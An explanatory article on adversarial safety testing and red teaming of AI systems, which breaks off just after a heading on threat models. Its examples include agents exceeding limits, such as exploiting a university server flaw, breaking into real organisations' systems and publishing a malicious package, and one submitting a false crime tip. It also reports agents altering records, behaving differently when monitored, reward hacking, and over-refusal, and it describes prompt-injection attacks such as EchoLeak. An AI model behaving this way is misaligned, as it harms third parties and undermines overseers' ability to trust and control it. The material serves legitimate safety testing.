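# Adversarial Safety Testing of AI Systems Before and After Release

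## What adversarial safety testing is and how it differs from performance testing

Adversarial safety testing is the systematic attempt to make an AI system behave in ways its makers do not want, so that they can find and fix the failures. The most common form is red teaming, in which people or programs act as an opponent, such as a fraudster or someone seeking instructions for a weapon. Developers do this before they release a system, and some continue afterwards.

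Most AI testing is performance testing, which measures how well a system does its intended job on typical or fixed tasks, without trying to make it do harm. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks for comparing systems. A coding benchmark, for instance, measures the share of programming problems that a system solves.

The model is the trained network, and the product is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. A safeguard is anything the developers add to prevent harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A threat model is a written statement of who or what could cause the harm, with what resources, and how.

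A hypothetical bank offers its customers an assistant that answers questions, reads uploaded documents and can issue refunds. It handles 5 million requests a week. To test its performance, the bank's staff would draw a couple of thousand requests from last month's traffic and count how many the assistant handled correctly. To test it adversarially, they would try to get a refund that the bank does not owe them.

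### The definitions in use

Official definitions of AI red-teaming mostly go back to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed that October. Section 3(d) defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", commonly carried out under controlled conditions and with the help of the system's developers. Under the order's definition, dedicated red teams usually do this testing, using "adversarial methods" to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

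NIST, the US standards agency, adopted only the first sentence of the order's definition and left out the second, which introduces the adversary. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), the agency's Special Publication 800-218A, uses the short version in its glossary and credits the order. NIST's online entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, has the same wording. Under the short version, a team that worked through a checklist of known bugs in the invented bank's assistant would be red-teaming it. Even the full definition may allow this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that testing under the order often uses adversarial methods but does not have to, which makes the term broader than it usually is in security.

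President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in June 2026 CIO Dive reported that a newer order makes government review of new models voluntary for companies. The definition is still in use. CDAO, the US Defense Department's digital and AI office, cites section 3(d) in its AI lexicon, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, quotes the first sentence, lightly altered, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

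In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) counted eight mentions of red-teaming in the order but found that it does not specify which behaviours a test should catch, who besides the developers should take part and with what resources, how to report the findings, or whether red-teaming is enough on its own. They also reviewed the published research and six real exercises, on systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria.

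Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation of safety and security. Most people in the field cannot mean that only outsiders can do it, because that would exclude Microsoft's in-house team, which dates from 2018 and had tested more than 100 of the company's generative AI products when Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) wrote up its lessons. The *Glossary of Terms* from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, most plainly defines it as probing AI systems adversarially "to find failures before attackers do".

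Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* defines adversarial testing as a systematic evaluation of how a model behaves on "malicious or inadvertently harmful input". The definition includes neither a team nor an attacker. Inadvertently harmful input includes innocent-looking queries about health, money, religion or a person's background, where a bad answer does harm whatever the user intended. For example, a customer who asks the invented bank's assistant which neighbourhoods are risky for a mortgage may mean no harm and still get a discriminatory reply.

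### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government used the same scheme, with the Soviet Union as red, and Feffer and colleagues date the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to look for weak points in its own classified computer systems, as an attacker would. Companies hired similar groups in the 1990s, often called tiger teams. AI developers took the practice from computer security. Microsoft's AI red team predates today's public chatbots, and by 2022 laboratories such as DeepMind and Anthropic were using the method on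 language models, the text-producing networks behind those chatbots.

Success is harder to define when testing a language model than in security testing. A security tester who tries to reach a locked database either reaches it or does not. With a language model, people must first agree on what counts as a successful attack, and they often disagree. After a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed how to define a successful attack among the field's open questions, along with the lack of any agreed best practice.

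### Five differences from performance testing

According to Google's guide, an ordinary performance test set should resemble the data the product will receive, while an adversarial one should contain inputs that could draw out a bad answer, including rare cases at the edge of what the product is for. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had typed to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the prompts in the collections were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is not necessarily a flaw, since ordinary users are not attackers. Kaur grants that the collections might resemble real attack traffic, but nobody has published enough of that traffic to check.

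Performance testing measures average results, while adversarial testing looks for the worst case, or as many distinct bad cases as the tester can find. Suppose the invented bank has two versions of its assistant, one that handles 97% of typical requests correctly and one that handles 95%. The first scores higher on a benchmark, but if a patient caller can talk it into emptying someone else's account and cannot do that to the second, the second is the better choice. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the usual aim of adversarial testing as coverage, a full view of a system's "harm surface", and adds that the practice has no coherent theory behind it. Feffer and colleagues found that testers on a time limit sometimes kept returning to a kind of harm that was easy to provoke, which raises the count of failures but leaves the rest of the surface unexplored.

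A performance test produces a score, whereas a red team naturally produces a description of a particular failure and the steps that led to it, which an engineer can use to reproduce and repair it. One of the eight lessons from Kumar and colleagues is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because benchmarks compare models on known harms and red teams find new ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally supplied qualitative findings but increasingly supplies numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge (a person, rule or model) counts as successful. They doubt that most comparisons of these rates are valid.

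A benchmark gives every system the same questions in the same words so that the scores can be compared, while a red-teamer changes her questions in response to the answers. If the invented bank's assistant refuses a refund and gives a reason, she can use that reason to decide what to try next. This back-and-forth is closer to real use, which *Reality Check* (2025) counts among the advantages of red teaming over static benchmarks.

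Fixed collections of adversarial prompts, such as AdvBench, fall somewhere between adversarial and performance testing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who build or evaluate such collections, describes the prompts as written to provoke failure, whereas ordinary benchmark questions check facts or skills. But the prompts do not change in response to the model, and a public collection becomes less useful over time because a model can learn to refuse the exact wordings without learning to refuse the same requests phrased differently. Kaur cites attacks that simply put a refused request in the past tense or in another language.

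Finally, a good result means something different in each kind of test. A high score on a performance test indicates that the system will probably do about as well on similar tasks. A clean adversarial test shows only that these testers, with this access and this much time, found nothing. CSET notes how easily people take it to mean more. When a company announces that it "will red-team this AI model for safety", it is promising to look for faults, but its audience takes this as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

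### The asymmetry of evidence

One reproduced failure is enough to show that an AI system can break a rule, but no number of good answers can rule that out. For example, if a tester gets a bank's assistant to issue a refund that its rules forbid, and does it again in front of a colleague, they know the assistant can do it. If she had tried all day and failed, the assistant might still be able to issue a forbidden refund.

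Kaur puts this in terms of odds, comparing the hypothesis that a model can produce some harmful output under at least one way of asking with the hypothesis that it cannot under any. Let ε be the probability that the test raises a false alarm. A reproduced failure multiplies the odds on "it can" by 1/ε, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate multiplies them by 20. A clean result barely changes the odds, because when the output is rare, a model that can produce it will nearly always look clean as well. The strength of the evidence from a found failure therefore depends entirely on ε, and a judge who often calls harmless answers harmful greatly weakens that evidence.

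The invented bank shows what this does at scale. Say the assistant wrongly grants a refund on 1 typical request in 100,000, and that the cause is an odd combination of circumstances: a closed joint account with a disputed charge in a foreign currency. Before launch, the bank's staff run 2,000 typical requests. Each one has a 0.99999 chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is

0.99999^2,000 ≈ 0.98.

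The bank will see a perfect score 98 times out of 100. Its test is not small by current standards. The largest of eight published test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and at this failure rate it would show no failures 97.9% of the time. A suite fifty times as large would still show none more than a third of the time.

After launch, the bank's assistant handles 5 million requests a week, so an error rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about 50 wrong refunds every week. The perfect score was close to the assistant's true accuracy of 99.999% on typical requests, but the test covered only those.

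Fifty accidental refunds of $40 cost the invented bank $2,000 a week, which it might never notice. An opponent could cause much larger losses, because the failures all occur under one combination of circumstances. A person who finds that combination can repeat it at will, a thousand times overnight if nothing stops the requests, and then tell others. For that person the failure rate is close to 100%. The figure of 1 in 100,000 described how seldom ordinary customers trigger the fault, so it depended on the customers as much as on the assistant. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the model, the way of asking, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that a change in any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

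A tester who thinks like an opponent is more likely to find the flaw than a test of 2,000 typical requests. She would read the refund rules, guess which cases the writers had forgotten, and try those. She might need a few dozen attempts. She might also miss the flaw, and then her clean report, like the perfect score, would wrongly suggest that there is none.

Kaur spends much of the paper arguing that clean results can be useful evidence. Where failures are common, their absence is surprising and therefore informative. Kaur compares a worse model with one that fails half as often, on a test of 520 prompts, and measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. If the worse model fails on 1 prompt in 100, a test with no failures gives 3.8 bits of evidence for the better model, which is strong. If the worse model fails on 1 in 100,000, a test with no failures gives only 0.004 bits,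 while a single failure gives about 1 bit in favour of the worse model, some 266 times as much. The two results give equally strong evidence when the worse model fails on around 1 prompt in 750.

Kaur also states the result as a ranking: at 1 in 100, the clean sheet outweighs a single observed failure by a factor of 1.4. That is correct, but it is a slightly odd comparison. The worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is itself a sign of the better one, and both results point the same way. The sturdier lesson is that the worth of a clean sheet depends on how often the failure would show up if it were there. (How many clean trials support which claim is a matter of statistics that belongs with the counting of successes.)

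The value of a clean result also depends on who did the testing. Kaur considers a hypothetical expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If that campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the worse model fails on 1 in 1,000. But estimating the 90% figure requires running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often have such models but almost never publish the rate.

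According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release on the expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and may change their behaviour accordingly. This ability, called evaluation awareness, weakens clean results from any kind of test. A model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. Evaluation awareness does not cast doubt on failures that testers have already seen.

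### The dispute over scope

In August 2023 thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models in a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, co-hosted by the White House. Among other things, they tried to make a model insist on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Since then, many people have taken AI red teaming to mean prompting a finished model until it misbehaves. Later that year CSET objected that such prompting is closer to software stress testing than to red teaming in the security sense. The narrow definition also leaves out theft of the model, tampering with its training data, and all AI systems that do not take typed instructions.

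Majumdar and colleagues go much further. They argue that a red team that starts with the finished product starts too late, because red teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan and its assumptions before anyone committed to it. They want lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will be used to join engineers in scrutinizing it at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They call this macro-level red teaming and include attacks on the model as a micro-level part of it.

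Under the proposal, a red team at the invented bank would ask at inception whether refunds need a language model at all, since a form with fixed rules might do. At design, it would ask why the assistant can pay out without a person's approval, and what happens when a customer uploads a document containing instructions to the assistant. At the data stage, it might ask whether the records behind the assistant underrepresent some customers. At retirement, it would ask what happens to millions of stored conversations. The team can ask all of these questions without writing a hostile prompt, and the one about approval could do more to limit the damage from a bad refund than a month of prompting.

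The argument for defining red teaming broadly is that harm often starts in decisions that prompting cannot reveal. The term's history, at least in the military, also supports Majumdar and colleagues' broad definition. But if the term covers too much, readers can't tell from it what was done. Feffer and colleagues share this worry, although they accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea" for many kinds of evaluation. They say that presenting it as the answer to every regulatory concern verges on "security theater". They propose a list of questions that an organisation should answer before, during and after each exercise, starting with which version of the system it tested and against which threat. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their own scheme would be hard to coordinate, and that it assumes cybersecurity practices will carry over to systems that behave probabilistically, which they may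 not.

Much of the disagreement arises because people want the results for different purposes. An organisation that wants to avoid harm has every reason to question its plans early and widely. A regulator or customer who wants evidence will find a critique of the plan hard to weigh, whereas an attack on a running system either produced the forbidden refund or did not, and a second team can check. It seems best to reserve "red teaming" for attacks on running systems, and to still critique plans but under another name. Usage has not settled, however, so when a company claims to have "red-teamed" its system, it is worth asking which it did.

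Most parties seem able to accept a middle position, which is to attack the whole product and not just the model. CSET gives the example of an app that passes data between a language model and other online services, where attacking only the model would miss any failures between them. In the invented bank's case, an attacker would get at the money through the refund tool and the upload feature.

People also disagree about whether red teaming requires the tester to act as an attacker. Most participants at CSET's workshop thought that it involves adversarial methods, but some practitioners say the term now covers safety work that involves no attacker. Microsoft's testers play harmless users as well as attackers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners and found that disciplinary background shaped whether they saw the work as open exploration or as sorting outputs into harmful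 and acceptable. The researchers worry that a field focused on malicious actors will overlook harms that nobody intends, such as a system handling some dialects worse than others. The definition at the start of this section covers both kinds of testing, because a test is adversarial when someone deliberately looks for failures, whether she is playing an attacker or a harmless user.

### Capability measurement and live monitoring

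Capability measurement estimates the most a system can do. For ordinary skills, it is a performance test. For dangerous skills, it comes close to red teaming, because evaluators push hard to find the maximum. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes capability evaluations from safeguard evaluations by whether safeguards are in place. To find the upper limit of a dangerous capability, evaluators test the model before adding safeguards, and may retrain it or give it extra tools. In safeguard evaluations, which come later, they try to get past the safeguards. An uplift study is a controlled trial of people, with no opponent. Researchers give one group access to the AI system and another group only, say, a web search, and compare how far each gets with a risky task.

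For the invented bank, the capability question is whether the underlying model could write a convincing fraudulent letter in the bank's name without safeguards. The adversarial question is whether a customer can get the assistant to write one. The bank could reasonably accept a model capable of writing the letter if it had good evidence that customers couldn't get the assistant to do so, though it would be relying more heavily on its safeguards than if the model lacked the capability. CSET reports that people often use the two terms interchangeably. To keep them separate, it suggests testing a version without safeguards alongside the protected one, so that the difference shows what the safeguards contribute. If neither version misbehaves, the testers have learned little about the safeguards, because there may have been nothing for them to stop.

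Live monitoring checks real use after release. Like adversarial testing, it aims to catch unwanted behaviour, but it covers far more cases. The invented bank's monitors cover all 5 million requests a week and could in principle spot the 50 bad refunds that the 2,000-request test missed. However, a monitor can flag a refund only after the money has gone, and only if it fits a pattern someone has set the monitor to recognise. Testers try to provoke such failures deliberately. Adversarial testing also has limits. An exercise, as CSET notes, records the system's state at one moment, and a change to the model, its safeguards or the make-up of the red team can alter the result. Each practice can inform the other. If a monitor at the invented bank flags three odd refunds on closed joint accounts, a tester can find out within the hour whether the pattern works every time.

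## The failures that testing is designed to find

Before starting, a tester must choose a role based on who or what would cause the failure. The cause might be a user, or an outsider who has never opened the product. Often nobody means any harm, and the tester then plays an ordinary customer or gives the system a task and watches what it does. The failures fall into seven kinds based on their cause, with some overlap.

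Security specialists usually sort failures differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, groups attacks on text-generating systems mainly by whether they damage the system's availability, the integrity of its outputs or the privacy of its data. It excludes failures that happen without an attacker, such as simple inaccuracy. That is reasonable in a security manual, but it would leave the invented bank with no category for cases where its assistant harms a customer by accident.

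### Users who want harmful help

The most familiar failure is that a model helps a user commit a crime when asked. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, including financial firms and government bodies. The AI carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the operation, and the people running it intervened only a few times (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

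In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for their developers, tested six models with 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyberattacks. The requests covered eight kinds of attacker skill and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A model judged the replies, marking a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every closed model from a leading laboratory stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

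Even a rate just under 1% leaves room for 18 successes, and an attacker needs only one. Each request was also a single message. Oathout and colleagues point out that real attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, so their company's graders judge whole conversations. A low success rate on single messages is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand a patient attacker. Patient attackers do find ways through, and in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems.

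### Instructions planted by an outsider

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as an email or a web page. The user does nothing wrong and may never learn of the attack.

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a worker's email and files. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how an attacker with no account could extract private data by sending a single crafted email. The attack chained several bypasses, evading a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions and getting around link redaction.

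The links matter because they can carry data out. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, explains that in the usual attack, planted instructions make the system fetch private data and write it into a link's address, so that a click sends the data to the attacker's server. He had seen this in a dozen products before EchoLeak, which was worse because it needed no click.

Aim Labs, the security team that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they did not need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. GCVE (2025), a public register of software flaws, lists EchoLeak's exploitation as "none". The flaw was proven in a real product, but there is no known case of anyone using it to steal data.

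Willison calls the underlying condition the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and has some way of sending data out. Any product with all three is open to the same attack, and removing any one of them prevents it. The invented bank's assistant reads account records and uploaded documents, and its refund tool gives an attacker a way to steal money directly. Suppose a dishonest builder sends a customer an invoice with instructions hidden in it. The customer uploads the invoice to dispute the bill, and the assistant pays a refund into the builder's account. A filter on the customer's own messages would miss the attack because the instructions are in the invoice, so a tester has to write such an invoice to find the flaw.

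### Harm with no opponent

In a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI reported in August 2025, Maria and Matt Raine, a Californian couple, say that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*). That week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges than in long ones, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

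OpenAI described two further weaknesses. The classifier that blocks dangerous content sometimes underestimated how serious the content was, and the model could miss distress in people who did not sound distressed. In OpenAI's example, a person who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A model that mistakes this for playfulness and asks interested questions may reinforce the belief.

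Nobody in these cases is attacking the system, so a test suite made of hostile requests will not include them. Conversation length is a second obstacle. Single-question tests cannot reveal a weakness that appears after a hundred messages, and a tester who opens a fresh chat for each attempt cannot see a risk that builds up across several chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) addresses the risk that builds up across chats. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on serious warning signs, so that a request that looks innocent can be read against what the same person wrote earlier.

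The reported gains are large but hard to interpret. OpenAI has said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm others, but it gave no starting rates. If the 50% refers to the share of safe replies, that share was at most two-thirds before the change, so the May test, which OpenAI deliberately built from difficult cases, was presumably much harder than the one that produced the 95% figure. Neither test measured how often the safeguards fail for real people in long conversations.

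### Leaks of private data

A system can leak data it can look up, such as a customer's records, and data the model memorised in training, since models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Vassilev and colleagues list these separately, along with attacks that extract a product's hidden instructions or information from other people's conversations.

This category overlaps with the others, because a prying user, an outsider or an accident can cause a leak. EchoLeak was both a prompt injection and a potential leak. A year later, in June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that could let an unauthorised outsider obtain information from the same product over a network. Microsoft attributed it to a failure to neutralise special elements in a command, much as it had with EchoLeak, so the earlier repair had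 evidently not prevented all attacks of this kind.

The remedy for a data leak depends on whether the model looked the data up or memorised them. If the invented bank's assistant shows one customer another's balance, engineers can restrict which records it may open while serving a given person. But if the bank had trained the model further on old customer chats, the model might complete a stranger's address when someone types the first line. Access rules would not prevent this, because the address is now part of the model, so the bank would have to filter the output or retrain. Testers can check for memorisation by adding a few invented customers' records to the training data and then trying to get the model to reveal them. Leaks are unusually easy to judge, because a private record either reached the wrong person or did not.

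### Worse treatment for some groups

Unequal treatment seldom shows up in a single incident, because each reply can look acceptable until someone compares replies across groups.

Suppose that the invented bank's assistant wrongly turns down 2% of valid refund requests written in fluent English and 5% of those written in poor English. The second group makes up 1 request in 20, so a test on 2,000 typical requests contains about 100 of them. The testers would expect five wrong refusals among those 100, compared with two if the error rate were 2%. About one time in eight, they would see two or fewer and conclude that nothing was wrong. Even if they see five, they still have to notice that all five requests were written in poor English.

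To remedy this, testers can write matched pairs, in which the same request appears twice with only the name, dialect or language changed. If a model refuses 2% of one group's requests and 5% of another's, a thousand pairs should yield about 20 refusals for the first group and 50 for the second, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. However, the method finds only the differences that someone thought to vary, and it needs people who know how each group writes. In its guidance *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers seeking its grants to allow for regional slang, coded terms, local crisis services and cultural norms, since these change both what a person in trouble types and what a good answer looks like. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists multilingual safety testing as a research priority.

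### Agents that break rules unasked

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, for example by running code or using websites. It can do harm while carrying out a harmless task.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a tip through the page's form, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip claimed the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Police records show that the tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

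It is not obvious which rule the model broke, because its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The police department objected to an AI system "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person" who knew something about a killing. Both accounts can be true, but the police's is more useful to a tester because she can check whether a false statement reached a real recipient, while she would have to infer a motive.

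Most of the conduct that Anthropic reported that October was what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run the calculations there. If the invented bank capped refunds at $500, an assistant would be doing the same thing if it settled an $800 claim with two payments of $400, each under the limit but together over it.

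Outright deception occurs too. Anthropic's alignment researchers have collected cases of agents altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. Testers mostly look for such conduct with staged scenarios, which give an agent the chance to misbehave without asking it to.

### Why a dangerous capability is not a misbehaviour

Misbehaviour is a matter of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do in a given situation. The ability to break into a computer network is not misbehaviour in itself, and security teams pay for that skill. Researchers measure propensity by varying the situation. If an agent deletes important messages less often when told that people are monitoring it, as in an example from the UK AI Security Institute, its conduct probably depends on whether anyone would notice.

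An accident in 2026 made the difference between the two unusually clear. Anthropic was testing its models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve hidden text. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total.

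The models had been assigned to break in, so the intrusions by themselves show capability and a badly sealed test. The models' conduct matters from the point where signs appeared that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on, in two of them because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then went back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was in 2026, and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model, which could also break in, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, but sees them as a possible sign that newer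 models behave better.

Capability is not harmful in itself, but safety testers measure it partly because it determines how much harm a safeguard failure could cause. A jailbreak that gets a model to attempt a virus design matters little unless the model can get the design right. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that leading models now surpass PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. The safety of those models depends mostly on their safeguards.

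People who download an open-weight model can also strip out its safeguards, and a thief who copies a closed model can try to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises evaluators to tie a capability test to a specific threat model, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than assume an attacker with unlimited means. A safeguard that was adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor, because capabilities rise quickly. AI models could complete 9% of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later.

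Capability tests can themselves be dangerous, as the accident showed. Anthropic ran the exercises without the misuse filters and monitoring it puts on released models, as is usual in such tests. It says those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the system declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. A standard example is a request for help with a port scan, which lists the open entry points on a network. An attacker may run one before breaking in, and a company's own staff run the same scan to find entry points they should close. Oathout and colleagues observe that the people who ask AI systems for this kind of help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. Refusing them takes help away from the honest majority, while an attacker can turn to a more permissive model.

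A test that counts only refusals rewards this failure. Suppose the invented bank collects 1,000 fraudulent refund requests and scores its assistant by the share it declines. An assistant that declines everything would score 100%, and so would one that declines the fraudulent requests but also turns away anyone who mentions a lost card. If those lost-card refusals affected only 1% of the 5 million weekly requests, 50,000 customers a week would leave without help, and the safety score would still be perfect.

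In its grant guidance, Anthropic asks evaluators to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal together, and lists measuring only one as a common flaw. Scale AI's testers write the same topic in four versions and check that the model's caution rises with the risk. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give a partial or high-level answer where a detailed one would be unsafe, so a simple count of refusals is even less informative. When OpenAI added safety notes to ChatGPT in 2026, it also checked that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without them. This is a useful check on general quality, but such an average could easily miss a small number of people whom the system wrongly treated as dangerous.

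How much over-refusal is tolerable depends on the subject. Oathout and colleagues argue that on most dangerous subjects, few of the people who want detailed instructions have a legitimate use for them, so refusing by default does little harm. Refusing by default does much more harm in computer security, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

### What testing can find before release and what only use reveals

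Testing before release works best on failures that someone can already describe. Testers can try each known kind of abuse, attack the safeguards directly, and give an agent enough tasks to expose gross misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of requests that violate the company's usage rules, of "reward hacking" (getting a good score without doing the task properly), and of safety when the model operates a computer or writes code. It also includes, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

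The Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that the worst behaviour such tests find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Tests miss some worse behaviour because it is rare. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in six of the runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, and four of the six involved the same company.

Other failures do not yet exist when developers run their tests. Microsoft had a classifier against prompt injection, and Aim Labs then found a new way around it. The ways people use a system also change. People first used ChatGPT largely for search, coding and writing, and OpenAI then saw them ask it for coaching, support and help with life decisions, which calls for quite different tests.

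Some effects of using an AI system appear only after a person has used it for a long time. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites an analysis of posts on r/ChatGPT, a forum for ChatGPT users, in which discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. No developer could have seen this in a few weeks of testing, but anyone reading the forum could have.

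Finally, the product changes. An update can undo good behaviour, as in April 2025, when a new version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering and OpenAI's evaluations missed it. A new tool can make an old weakness serious. Once the invented bank's assistant can issue refunds, a customer who could previously only talk it into a false statement can talk it into paying them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests whenever developers retrain the model, change its mix of data, add a tool or build it into a larger system.

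| Failure | Who pushes | What counts as failure | Findable before release? | What reveals it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | A user with bad intent | Help specific enough to act on | Mostly, for known tactics | Misuse monitoring, victims, police |
| Prompt injection | An outsider, through an email, page or file | The system follows the outsider's instructions | Known patterns, yes; new chains of bypasses, often not | Security researchers, unusual outgoing data or payments |
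| Harm to an ordinary or distressed user | Nobody | A reply that makes the person's situation worse, however late in the exchange | Partly, if testers hold long conversations; effects of months of use, no | Complaints, clinicians, user forums, lawsuits |
| Leak of private data | A user, an outsider or nobody | A private record reaches someone with no right to it | Faults in access, mostly; memorised text, in part | Security reports, people who recognise their own data |
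| Worse treatment of a group | Nobody | The same request gets a worse result when only the group differs | Yes, for the groups and languages that testers compare | Outcome statistics by group, complaints |
| Agent misconduct | Nobody; an obstacle in the task may be enough | An action outside the agent's instructions, or a false account of what it did | Gross forms, yes; rare ones, or ones it avoids when it recognises a test, often not | Transcript reviews, owners of affected systems |
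| Over-refusal | Nobody | The system declines a legitimate request | Yes, if the test includes harmless requests that look risky | Complaints, abandoned conversations |

The last column lists what can reveal a failure, though this may take a long time. Anthropic discovered the false tip in Philadelphia on 28 September 2026, ten weeks after its model had sent it, and told the police the following week. They called the delay unacceptable. The break-ins during the hacking exercises began in April 2026 and came to light on 24 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape by its own models and Anthropic went back through its logs. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four cases, all in exercises from the same outside firm, according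 to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, but nobody searched them for it until July.

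## Planning a test: targets, testers and access

The invented bank cannot test for every kind of failure at once, so its staff must choose a few targets and decide how to test each one before testing starts. The order of these decisions matters because each one narrows the next. For example, the bank has to decide whom it is worried about before it can say what that person would count as a success.

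### Writing the threat model

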